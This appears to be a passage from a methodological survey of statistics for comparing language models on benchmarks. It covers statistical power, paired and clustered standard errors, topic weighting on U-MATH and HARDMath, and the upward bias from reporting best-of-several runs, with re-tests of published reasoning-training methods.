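The small difference between the approximate and exact tests affects whether a result is significant only in borderline cases. Kotawala found one on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points, and the p-value is 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one. Which side of 0.05 the result falls on means little here, because the evidence is practically the same.

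### How large a gap can a test set reveal?

A gap that isn't significant may still be real, because the test set may have been too small to reveal it. Power is the probability that a statistical test gives a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. Suppose model A's true accuracy is 5 points higher than model B's, and the models disagree on 20% of problems. On 272 problems, the paired standard error is 2.7 points and the power is about 46%, so the comparison would miss the difference more often than not. If the models disagreed on only 10% of problems, the power would be about 75%.

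The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap for which the power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would exceed that threshold only half the time. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

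Miller writes out the standard error for two models that each work through the same n problems R times. Let W_A and W_B be the models' run-to-run variances, as defined for single scores. Let ω² be the variance, from problem to problem, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. Then

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √((ω² + W_A/R + W_B/R)/n).

Miller's illustration uses ω² = 1/9 and W_A = W_B = 1/6, the value from the earlier example with evenly spread chances. With one run each, the variances add up to 4/9, and the formula becomes 1.87/√n.

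| Number of problems | One run each (points) | Run-to-run error averaged away (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 17 |
| 244 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 272 | 11 | 5.7 |
| 387 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,100 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Removing run-to-run error leaves only ω², which is a quarter of the total variance here, so the minimum detectable difference halves. A moderate number of runs achieves most of this reduction. Miller calculates that with 198 problems, increasing the runs of each model from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

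Miller derives the value of 1/9 from two models whose chances of solving a problem each have a variance of 1/12 and are correlated at 0.5, but those inputs give 1/12. A correlation of one third would give 1/9. Correcting the error changes the result only from 11.3 points to 11.0 with one run each on 272 problems, and from 5.7 to 4.9 with run-to-run error averaged away.

Published gaps are often smaller than the values in the table. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined GLUE, a collection of English-language tests that was then a standard way to compare models. For three of its test sets, the improvements that papers typically claimed were well below the minimum detectable difference. On the smallest, WNLI, with 147 examples, the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points, and the minimum detectable difference was about 5.3. Most of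 the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Card and colleagues explain that such results tend to exaggerate the true difference and sometimes have the wrong sign. Suppose two models have a true gap of 5 points on a 30-problem set, and the standard error of the gap is 9.1 points. Only an observed gap of about 18 points or more would be significant, so every significant result would be at least three and a half times the size of the true gap. Significant results would occur less than 9% of the time, and about one in 14 of them would favour the weaker model. If developers publish only their significant gains, most of the gains readers see will be exaggerated.

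Larger sets have the same problem when the models are close. Kotawala checked whether four benchmarks had enough problems to detect the displayed gaps between 40 pairs of openly available models with 80% power. There were too few problems for 11 pairs, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. There were enough for all 23 pairs with gaps above 5 points.

This criterion is stricter than statistical significance, since it requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. The HellaSwag gap of 0.46 points is significant by the approximate test, but the benchmark has about half the questions needed for 80% power. Kotawala notes that two models can fail the criterion and still differ in ability. The criterion also treats the observed gap as the true gap, although the observed gap is uncertain. It is a useful warning about a leaderboard, but a researcher planning a comparison should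 decide in advance what size of gap matters.

### What Wang measured

Miller's variances are invented for illustration. Wang measured real variances by comparing every pair of models on a range of benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. The benchmarks include MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with one answer per task. For each pair, Wang estimated the total standard error of the gap and, where there were several answers per problem, split it into run-to-run error and problem-sampling error. The charts leave out pairs whose gap exceeds five standard errors, because it is clear which of those models is better.

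The total turned out to be quite predictable. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n).

An unpaired comparison of two similar models has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/n, so the rule implies that pairing typically halves the variance. Kotawala's 40 model pairs fit this well. For the median pair, an unpaired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

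Wang explains the rule with a simple statistical model in which the chances of success follow a U-shaped Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, so most problems are either easy or hard and a few are in between. Each language model's run-to-run variance is then p(1 − p)/2, and the variances of two similar models add up to p(1 − p). If each problem is equally hard for both models, the gap has no problem-sampling error, only run-to-run error.

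The rule is useful because most developers publish only total scores. It implies that two models scoring about 50% will disagree on roughly a quarter of the problems. On OCWCourses that would be 68 problems, and a lead of 14 would mean that one model solved 41 of them and the other solved the remaining 27, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.11. Without further information, the most reasonable guess is that the gap between A and B isn't significant.

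The rule also gives smaller minimum detectable differences than Miller's illustration. For two models that score around 50%, with one run each, the minimum is about 26 points with 30 problems, 8.5 with 272 and 7.1 with 387. These are three quarters of the values in the table, because real models' marks are more closely correlated than the illustration assumes.

*VERITAS* reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 10 more MiniF2F problems than GPT-6 Luna. At their accuracy of about 85%, the rule gives a standard error of 2.3 points, so the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of significance. This estimate is rough because both models used a search procedure, while Wang's measurements come mostly from single answers. A count of the problems that only one model solved would show whether the gap is significant.

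Wang reports several exceptions to this pattern. When models are close to random guessing on a multiple-choice test, their correct answers overlap less, and the paired standard error is closer to the unpaired one. Some pairs involving nearly deterministic systems are also exceptions. All the data come from tests where each answer is scored as right or wrong, and the analysis doesn't account for groups of related problems.

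### Why repetition helps more with gaps

Wang also finds that run-to-run error is usually larger than problem-sampling error in a paired comparison. On MATH500, the problem-sampling part of the standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run part. In that case, averaging over unlimited runs would narrow the error bar on the gap by more than 55%.

Repeated runs can help measure the gap between two models even when they do little for either score alone, because most of a single score's variance comes from the choice of problems. When both models answer the same problems, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and hardly changes the gap, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the problem-sampling error. Run-to-run error doesn't cancel, because the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the other's, so the variances add up.

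Suppose that differences between problems account for 68% of the single-run variance, the average from Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues. Then a model that scores 50% has V = 0.17 and W = 0.08, and repeated runs can narrow the error bar of its own score by at most 18%. For the gap between two such models, the variance per problem with one run each is 2V(1 − c) + 2W, where c is the correlation between their chances of solving each problem.

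| Correlation between the models' chances | Problem-sampling variance of the gap | Run-to-run variance of the gap | Largest possible narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.034 | 0.16 | 58% |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 86% |

With these variances, run-to-run error is the larger part of the error once the correlation exceeds about 0.53. Models trained on similar data with similar methods can easily reach that correlation, and Wang explains the finding the same way.

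Pairing helps most when the two models are versions of the same model. Wang compared two versions of one model, each trained further by a different method, on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired comparison showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the results gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each version's marks over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5, with no change to the 500 tasks.

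Temperature changes the balance between the two kinds of error. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that problem-sampling error was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run-to-run error was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. This helps explain why repeated runs helped Zhou and colleagues so little, since they used a temperature of 0.3 for most models. They ranked 16 models and compared neighbours by resampling whole problems, but couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs at the 95% level. For comparisons between two prompts rather than two models, they estimated a minimum detectable difference of about 5 points, which is small for 99 problems.

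The same applies to the 6.9-point gap that Lin and colleagues reported between two training methods on AIME 2024. Run-to-run error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but problem-sampling error also matters. If differences between problems account for 66% of the single-run variance, as they did for the small DeepSeek model, the gap is significant only if the two models' chances of solving each problem have a correlation above about 0.94. That is possible for two versions of one model, but checking it would require their marks on the 30 individual problems, not just the published averages.

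A significance test can show that a gap is unlikely to be chance, but not whether the gap is large enough to matter. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, each of which model A has a 60% chance of answering correctly and model B a 61% chance. With one run each, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, too large to detect a one-point difference. Many runs would establish that B is better. But a majority vote over many answers to each question would score 100% with either model, so the difference would have no practical value for that use.

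### Comparing models on very small sets

The paired standard error has the same weakness as the normal interval for a single score. If two models solve exactly the same problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the models could differ on other problems.

The paired normal interval can be too narrow even when the two models' results differ. Suppose A solves 20 of 30 problems and B solves 16 of those 20 and no others. The gap is 13.3 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 25 points, which excludes zero. But the models differ on only four problems, all solved by A, and the exact p-value for that result is 0.125. The evidence is therefore much weaker than it appears from the interval.

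Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals for gaps using the same kind of simulation they had used for single scores. When two models' results were independent, the normal-approximation interval contained the true gap much less often than it should have on small sets of problems. A Bayesian interval did well at every size. It is easy to calculate by drawing a few thousand plausible accuracies from each model's Beta distribution, subtracting them in pairs, and taking the middle 95% of the differences.

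For the paired case, they simulated models that tend to succeed on the same problems. For each problem, they drew two correlated random numbers, one per model, and counted the problem as solved if the model's number was above zero. The correlation varied between simulated data sets but was usually positive. On small data sets, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried, including the paired normal interval and the bootstrap, contained the true gap too rarely.

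They recommend a paired Bayesian interval for small sets. It starts from a broad range of possible accuracies and correlations and gives more weight to the combinations that best fit four counts: the problems solved by both models, by A alone, by B alone and by neither. It takes more code than the unpaired Bayesian interval but runs in a fraction of a second. They consider the unpaired interval a reasonable, easier alternative, though it tends to be wider because it ignores the correlation between the models' results.

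They also checked whether the recommendation depends on their assumptions. When they set both models' true accuracies to the same value, the paired Bayesian and paired normal intervals performed similarly. The Bayesian interval was more robust when the true accuracies differed, so the choice of method matters most when there is a real gap.

In the example with 20 and 16 correct answers, the unpaired Bayesian interval runs from roughly −11 to 36 points. The same calculation gives a probability of about 85% that A is the better model. Readers often want to know this probability, and a p-value can't provide it. With only 30 problems, the probability still depends somewhat on the method's starting assumption.

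## How does the choice of topics change the score?

A benchmark score averages a model's accuracy across topics, weighting each topic by its number of problems. Accuracy can differ by 50 percentage points between topics, so changing the mix of topics can move the score much more than chance does. Adding more problems in the same proportions doesn't reduce this effect. Many benchmarks also contain groups of related problems, which provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

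### The score as a weighted average

Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the topics' shares of the problems in a test set, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the model's accuracies in those topics. Then

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

The target population has its own shares, t₁, t₂ and so on. Even if the problems in each topic represent that topic perfectly, the score will miss the accuracy over the target population by

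b = (w₁ − t₁)a₁ + (w₂ − t₂)a₂ + …

The number of problems doesn't appear in this expression, so a set ten times as large with the same shares has the same error. The error is zero if the shares match, or if the model does equally well in every topic.

Models rarely do equally well on every topic. U-MATH has 150 text problems in each of six subjects, and Chernyshev and colleagues published the scores by subject. The table shows these scores for Ministral 8B, a small open model from Mistral, and for OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested.

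| Subject | Ministral 8B | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Precalculus | 47.3% | 99.3% |
| Sequences and series | 18.0% | 93.3% |
| Differential calculus | 13.3% | 86.0% |
| Multivariable calculus | 12.7% | 92.0% |
| Integral calculus | 10.0% | 90.7% |
| All six, equal weights | 26.9% | 93.1% |
| Algebra and precalculus only | 53.7% | 98.3% |
| Differential and integral calculus only | 11.7% | 88.3% |

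Ministral scores 26.9% when all six subjects count equally. It would score about 54% on a test of only algebra and precalculus, and about 12% on a test of only differential and integral calculus. The algebra and precalculus score would overestimate the six-subject score by about 27 points. Its 95% interval would run from 48% to 59% with 300 problems and from 52% to 55% with 5,000, so neither interval would contain 26.9%.

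o1 failed 5 of the 300 algebra and precalculus problems and 35 of the 300 differential and integral calculus problems. Its scores on these two narrower tests differ by only 10 percentage points, but its failure rate is seven times as high on the calculus test.

The mix can also change the order of two models. Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have nearly the same six-subject score, 39.9% and 40.7%. Mistral Small leads by 6.0 points in algebra and precalculus, and Claude leads by 4.7 points in the three calculus subjects. (The table in the U-MATH paper has 32 models and so almost 500 pairs. A pair picked out because it shows a reversal probably owes some of it to luck.)

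*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), like U-MATH, found large differences between subjects. It tested 23 models on 5,062 undergraduate problems in 16 subjects. On its strictest measure, the models averaged 62.8% in arithmetic and less than 10% in abstract algebra, differential equations and financial mathematics.

Two features of U-MATH affect how well Ministral's subject scores predict its performance on ordinary coursework. First, Chernyshev and colleagues selected hard problems using small models, including Mistral 7B, which comes from the same company as Ministral, so Ministral would probably score higher on typical exercises. Second, they give credit only if every part of a problem is right. This makes full credit harder to get in differential calculus, where a problem has 2.4 questions on average. Integral calculus problems average 1.1 questions, so the scoring rule can't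 explain the low score there.

### Why scores by topic are fragile

Publishing a score for each topic lets readers see the mix of topics behind the overall score, but each topic's score is based on far fewer problems. With 150 problems, the 95% margin of error at a score of 50% is about 8 percentage points. Most benchmarks have far fewer than 150 problems per topic.

U-MATH's 200 problems with images are spread unevenly across subjects: 70 in differential calculus, 58 in integral calculus, 30 in algebra, 28 in multivariable calculus, 10 in precalculus and 4 in sequences and series. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 200 undergraduate proof problems in 11 subjects and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams in 5 subjects. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and Bowyer and colleagues note that some categories have fewer than three. The margins below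 are half the width of the Wilson interval.

| Cell | Problems | 95% margin at 50% (± points) |
|---|---|---|
| U-MATH, any subject, text | 150 | 8 |
| U-MATH, differential calculus, images | 70 | 11 |
| AdvancedMathBench, undergraduate probability | 33 | 16 |
| AdvancedMathBench, doctoral graph theory | 14 | 23 |
| FrontierMath, average category | 13 | 24 |
| AdvancedMathBench, doctoral analysis | 5 | 33 |
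| U-MATH, sequences and series, images | 4 | 35 |
| AdvancedMathBench, undergraduate graph theory | 3 | 37 |

Scores based on very few problems can rank models implausibly. Athene-V2 Chat, which can't process images, solved three of U-MATH's four image problems on sequences and series from the text alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which can process images, solved one. Over all 200 image problems, Gemini scored 58.5% and Athene 19.0%. Chernyshev and colleagues put an asterisk on columns with fewer than 30 problems, a sensible minimum precaution.

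Anyone who looks at many topics will also find some surprises by chance. If a table gives 95% intervals for six topics, the probability that at least one misses the true value is about 26%. With 23 topics, it is about 69%. Replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.64 gives 95% confidence in all six intervals at once, but makes each one a third wider.

Bowyer and colleagues argue that when a benchmark consists of distinct sub-tasks, one shouldn't use its total size to justify the normal approximation, and that each sub-task needs its own analysis. This is right for claims about a sub-task but too strict for the overall score. A weighted average of several independent topic scores still has a calculable standard error, which is slightly smaller than the simple formula gives if the topic shares are fixed in advance.

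### Related problems

The formulas so far assume that problems are independent, but problems often come in related groups. A reading test may have several questions about one passage, an exercise may have parts that build on each other, and a program can produce many versions of one template by changing the numbers. A model that misreads the passage or doesn't know the method tends to fail on the whole group.

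Let m be the number of problems in each group, and let r be the correlation between a model's marks on two problems from the same group. If each mark has variance v, the total for one group has variance mv(1 + (m − 1)r), since each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds rv. The variance of the score is then v(1 + (m − 1)r)/n instead of v/n. The set is as precise as a smaller set of independent problems, whose size is the effective sample size:

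effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

A benchmark might have 300 problems that come from 100 exercises with three parts each. If r is 0.5, the effective sample size is 300/2 = 150, and the 95% margin at a score of 50% rises from 5.7 points to 8.0. If r were 1, the effective sample size would be 100, or one problem per exercise. Pooled runs are a special case in which each group consists of repeated answers to one problem.

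In practice, nobody needs to know r. The clustered standard error, which Miller takes from the social sciences, estimates the effect directly from the marks:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of (mark − score) within the group)²).

At a score of 50%, each mark differs from the score by 0.5. A three-part exercise with all parts correct contributes (1.5)² = 2.25 to the sum, whereas three unrelated correct answers would contribute 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If right and wrong answers are freely mixed within groups, the differences largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

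Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns follow from the measured ratios. The correlations are approximate because the number of questions varies by passage.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size | Implied r |
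|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 0.09 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but gives almost three times as much information, because it has fewer questions per passage (about 3, compared with 16 in DROP) and questions on the same passage are much less correlated.

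The clustered standard error, like the normal interval, works poorly on small sets. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it contained the true accuracy too rarely when there were few problems. Only a Bayesian model that let accuracy differ between groups of problems had the right coverage at every size they tried.

Using templates to write several versions of a problem causes a similar loss of effective sample size. Xu and colleagues made three versions of each of their 5,062 problems, with different numbers, giving 15,186 questions in all. OpenAI's o1-mini answered 68.0% of the questions correctly and solved all three versions of 56.3% of the problems. If its results on the three versions had been independent, it would have solved all three only 31% of the time (0.68³). These two percentages imply that r, the correlation between versions, lies between about 0.46 and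 0.73, so the 15,186 questions are equivalent to between roughly 6,200 and 7,900 independent ones. Tripling the number of questions therefore increased the effective sample size by between a fifth and just over a half.

### HARDMath: many problems of a few types

The HARDMath benchmark has 1,466 problems in applied mathematics, more than five times as many as CHAMP or OCWCourses. Fan, Martinson and colleagues (2024) describe it in *HARDMATH* as the largest graduate-level dataset. It has a main collection of 1,060 problems, a test set of 366, and 40 word problems that people wrote. A program generated all the other problems from seven types, and all of them use one central method, dominant balance, which means keeping only the largest terms of an equation and solving what remains.

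Some types are very narrow. One of them asks the model to rescale the variable in Ax^g + Bx^h + C so that the expression becomes εy^g + y^h + 1, and to give ε in terms of A, B and C. The answer is always

ε = (A/C)(C/B)^(g/h).

Only the exponents change from problem to problem. They are whole numbers below 10, with g larger than h, which allows 36 different problems. (One of the paper's examples has an exponent of 10, and including 10 raises the number to 45.) A model that knows the formula can solve them all, so a second problem of this type adds almost no information.

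Scores differ widely between types of problem. With five worked examples in the prompt, o1-mini scored 84.5% on rescaling problems, 62.1% on roots of polynomials, 46.5% on integrals and 30.6% on differential equations. Its overall score was 62.3%, against 43.8% for GPT-4. Most of this gap comes from the rescaling problems, where o1-mini led by 36 points, compared with 5 to 9 points on each of the other types. If the four types counted equally, the gap would shrink from 18.5 points to 13.7.

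The precision of the 366-problem score depends on which problems it is meant to represent. The ordinary standard error is about right if they are the problems that this program could generate. If the score is meant to represent approximation methods in general, each class of problem is one large group. The spread of o1-mini's four class scores implies an r of roughly 0.2, although four classes allow only a crude estimate. With about 92 problems per class, the effective sample size is about 19. Generating more problems in these classes would hardly raise it, because for large groups the formula approaches the number of groups divided by r, which is 4/0.2 = 20.

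Fan and colleagues stress that their program can produce any number of problems, which is useful for training models and for replacing problems that models may have memorized. But measuring models' ability in applied mathematics more precisely would require more types of problem.

### How related are the problems in the small sets?

More than a third of the problems in OCWCourses come from one of its nine courses, solid-state chemistry. When groups differ in size, m in the formula becomes the average size of the group that a randomly chosen problem belongs to, about 58 here. If the target is undergraduate science in general, an r of only 0.02 within courses would cut the effective sample size from 272 to about 130, and an r of 0.1 would cut it to about 40. If the target is only these nine courses, similarity within courses doesn't reduce the effective sample size. Parts of the same exercise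 would be more closely related than problems that only share a course. Lewkowycz and colleagues published the text of every problem, so anyone with a model's mark on each one could group such parts and calculate a clustered standard error.

Mao and colleagues labelled the problems in CHAMP with 54 mathematical concepts, such as the formula for a difference of squares. Problems have 1.4 concepts on average, so each concept applies to about seven problems. If the set consisted of separate groups of seven with an r of 0.1, its effective sample size would be about 170 instead of 270, and the margin at a score of 50% would rise from 6.0 points to 7.5. The true loss of precision may be smaller, because Mao and colleagues chose problems that need a specific trick rather than a routine use of known facts. CHAMP's reliance on one book is harder to allow for, because the variation in scores between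 sources cannot be calculated from a single source.

No statement in MiniF2F depends on another, but some can be proved with the same tools. Zheng and colleagues tested a simple search program that used no language model and applied a fixed list of Lean's automatic tools. It proved 44 of the 244 test statements. Any prover that uses those tools well should solve nearly all of these 44, so they do little to distinguish such provers. More than half of the statements come from the MATH dataset, so high scores on MATH and MiniF2F are not fully independent evidence.

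### Three remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is stratified sampling. The makers of a benchmark decide how many problems each topic should have and then draw problems at random within each topic. This removes the chance variation in the topic shares. If the shares match the target, the variance of the score becomes

(p(1 − p) − B)/n,

where B is the variance of the model's accuracies between topics. Stratifying costs nothing in precision, but the gain is often small. For Ministral on the text problems in U-MATH, B is 0.038, and the 95% margin falls from 2.9 points to 2.6, as if the set had 24% more problems. For o1, whose accuracies differ much less, the gain is equivalent to only 3% more problems.

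Zheng and colleagues stratified the two halves of MiniF2F by source and difficulty, and the halves are well matched. GPT-f proved 23.9% of the validation half and 24.6% of the test half. But both halves have almost no geometry or combinatorics, so matching them to each other does not make either one representative of olympiad mathematics as a whole.

An existing set can be brought closer to a target by reweighting. One calculates the accuracy in each topic and averages these accuracies with the target shares t₁, t₂ and so on instead of the set's own. If the marks have about the same variance in every topic, the effective sample size becomes

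1 / (t₁²/n₁ + t₂²/n₂ + …),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of problems in the topics. The cost is high when a thin topic gets a large weight. Giving equal weight to the 11 undergraduate subjects in AdvancedMathBench would make each of the three graph-theory problems count 11 times as much as a probability problem. The effective sample size would fall from 200 to 98, and the margin at 50% would rise from 6.9 points to 9.9. No weight can help a topic that has no problems at all, such as geometry in CHAMP.

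Reporting a score for each topic lets readers choose their own weights. But with K topics of equal size, each topic's error bar is √K times as wide as the whole set's, or about 2.4 times as wide for the six subjects in U-MATH. The table compares the options for Ministral, using the example of a course that is 40% differential calculus, 40% integral calculus and 20% sequences and series.

| Use of U-MATH's text problems | Score | 95% margin (± points) |
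|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, topic shares left to chance | 26.9% | 2.9 |
| Equal weights, topic shares fixed in advance | 26.9% | 2.6 |
| Reweighted to the example course | 12.9% | 3.2 |
| Integral calculus alone | 10.0% | 4.8 |
| Algebra alone | 60.0% | 7.8 |

Reweighting halves the score here and widens the margin by only 0.6 points, so the correction is well worth making. But Ministral could get any score from 10% to 60% depending on the weights chosen, so researchers should state the target shares before they see the results.

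### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Even with the right weights, a benchmark may test something narrower than its name implies. Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, and Mao and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer on CHAMP through wrong steps. Kong and colleagues criticise final-answer benchmarks for the same reason and mark whole proofs instead. The best model they tested, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5% on undergraduate problems and 48.9% on doctoral ones, well below its results on school contests. This gap alone doesn't show that final-answer tests overstate ability, because the problems cover different subjects and Kong and colleagues had removed those for which models consistently produced good proofs.

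The paper also reports that undergraduate scores don't reliably predict doctoral ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat the open model Qwen3.5 by 6.5 points on the undergraduate problems but trailed it by 15.7 points on the doctoral ones. The 15.7-point gap is probably too large to be chance, even on 45 problems, though the paper singles out Gemini as an example of a large drop, and a case picked that way is more likely to owe part of its drop to chance. Graph theory makes up 1.5% of the undergraduate problems and 31% of the doctoral ones, so the change in order could reflect a difference in topics as well as in level.

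Mathematical ability may also be more than one skill. Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote proofs with how well they judged proofs of the same 31 doctoral problems. The rank correlation was 0.21, which they take as evidence that one skill doesn't predict the other. With only 11 models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so a fairly strong link remains possible. There is better evidence of a link for one part of judging. Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a correlation of 0.78.

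Xu and colleagues measure "true reasoning" by the share of problems that a model solves in all three versions. By that measure, o1-mini scores 56.3% instead of 68.0%. But the score depends on the number of versions, since adding a fourth could lower it but not raise it. A model can also fail on one version because of an arithmetic error, and they report that calculation errors were a major cause of o1-mini's failures.

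A model's score on U-MATH can depend on which subjects count as university mathematics. A third of the text problems are in algebra and precalculus, which many students take before university, though teachers at a US university judged only 4.3% of the benchmark's problems to be at high-school level. Without those two subjects, Ministral's score falls from 26.9% to 13.5%. Chernyshev and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out subjects such as complex analysis.

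## Which errors push a score in one direction?

Reporting the best of several results raises a score, and so does training on the test problems. Faulty problems and marking errors can raise or lower it, depending on the fault and on how strong the model is. Picking the best result distorts a score most when the problem set is small, but the other three errors can distort a score on 5,000 problems as much as a score on 30.

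### Publishing the best of several results

Suppose a team trains ten equally good versions of a model, runs each once on the same problems and publishes the highest score. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the centre. The standard deviation between runs is √(W/n), so the published score is too high by an average of 1.54√(W/n). The table uses W = 1/6, the value from Miller's example.

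| Versions tried | Standard deviations too high | Points too high, 30 problems | 272 problems | 5,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 19 | 6 | 1.4 |

A small problem set by itself only makes scores vary more, so a single run is as likely to be too low as too high. Reporting only the best of several runs pushes the score upward because it discards the low scores. This effect is often smaller for real models, which tend to be more consistent from run to run than the one in Miller's example. The small DeepSeek model's scores had a standard deviation across runs of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and 1.0 on OCWCourses, so the best of ten runs would be about 7 points too high on the first and 1.5 on the second.

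An easy set of problems raises all ten scores together and doesn't affect which version comes first. If the versions are interchangeable, running the winner again on the same problems removes the bias, because it came only from luck in the first run's answers. But versions of a model also differ in which problems they can solve, and the winner may be the one that happens to suit these 30, an advantage that repeat runs don't remove. A fresh test set removes both kinds of bias, which is why MiniF2F has one half for choosing between versions and another for the final score.

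*RLDISCOVER* (2026), a study outside mathematics, used a language model to design learning algorithms for simulated control tasks and kept the best of many candidates. In a rerun, the selected algorithms scored lower than in the selection round on 7 of 9 tasks and higher on the other two. Choosing the highest scorers would be expected to produce such drops, but if lower and higher scores were equally likely, at least seven of nine would still be lower 9% of the time.

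Selection is tempting because confirming a small gain takes many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that if scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between random seeds, confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds per version. Picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would show a gain of nearly 8 points without any real improvement.

A team that tries only one seed can report an improvement that other seeds would not show. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a model learned from its own majority-vote answers and was tested on the same 175 problems with three seeds. It gained 20 problems and lost 11 with one seed, gained 19 and lost 29 with another, and gained 18 and lost 24 with the third.

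### What happened when researchers re-tested published methods

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models that other teams had trained to reason better. Most of those teams used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model with the same software and type of rented processor, using the best sampling settings for each. They averaged ten runs on the AIME and AMC sets and three on MATH500, OCWCourses and OlympiadBench. The table shows each method's gain in points over the model it started from.

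| Starting model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| | Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| | Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −1.9 |
| | II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| | STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| | FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +0.3 |
| | DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | +2.0 | +2.0 | +12.8 |
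| | Oat-Zero | +7.3 | +0.1 | +17.1 |
| | LIMR | +10.0 | −0.9 | +17.6 |

They concluded that most variants of the distilled model brought no meaningful improvement and that only DeepScaleR's gains were robust and significant across benchmarks. They also concluded that several gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025, and took this as a sign of overfitting, where a method works better on the familiar test than on new ones.

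The published standard deviations support some of these claims better than others. The AIME gains have run-to-run standard errors of about 1.5 to 3 points. DeepScaleR's gains are more than three standard errors on both exams, but its half-point gain on OCWCourses could easily be chance. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors, so run-to-run error alone is unlikely to explain it either. Calling that gain insignificant makes sense only if one also allows for the choice of problems.

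The evidence of overfitting is weak for FastCuRL. Its gain fell by 2.9 points, from 7.6 to 4.7, and the standard error of that drop is also 2.9. For LIMR and Oat-Zero, the drops are 10.9 and 7.2 points, with standard errors of just over 2, so random variation in the answers does not fully explain the difference between the two exams.

AIME 2025 is easy enough to show improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from solutions usually written by a stronger model. One model trained this way, s1.1, scored 6.7 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 and 13.7 points higher on AIME 2025.

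Selection can't account for all the disappointing results. The Open-RS team reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, that team averaged 32 answers per AIME problem, which would leave a run-to-run error of about one point. Even picking the best of ten equally good versions would add only one or two points. Selection is a better explanation for results based on few answers, such as those of LIMR (four per problem) and Oat-Zero (one). Yet those two kept large gains on AIME 2024 when Hochlehnert and colleagues ran them ten times. If selection played a part, it therefore favoured versions that suited those 30 problems.

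Differences in setup can change scores just as much. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, changing only the temperature moved scores by up to 15%, and cutting answers short lowered them. Running the same model on five computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8%. Some of that spread is probably run-to-run variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, five averages of ten runs each would typically span about 4 points by chance.

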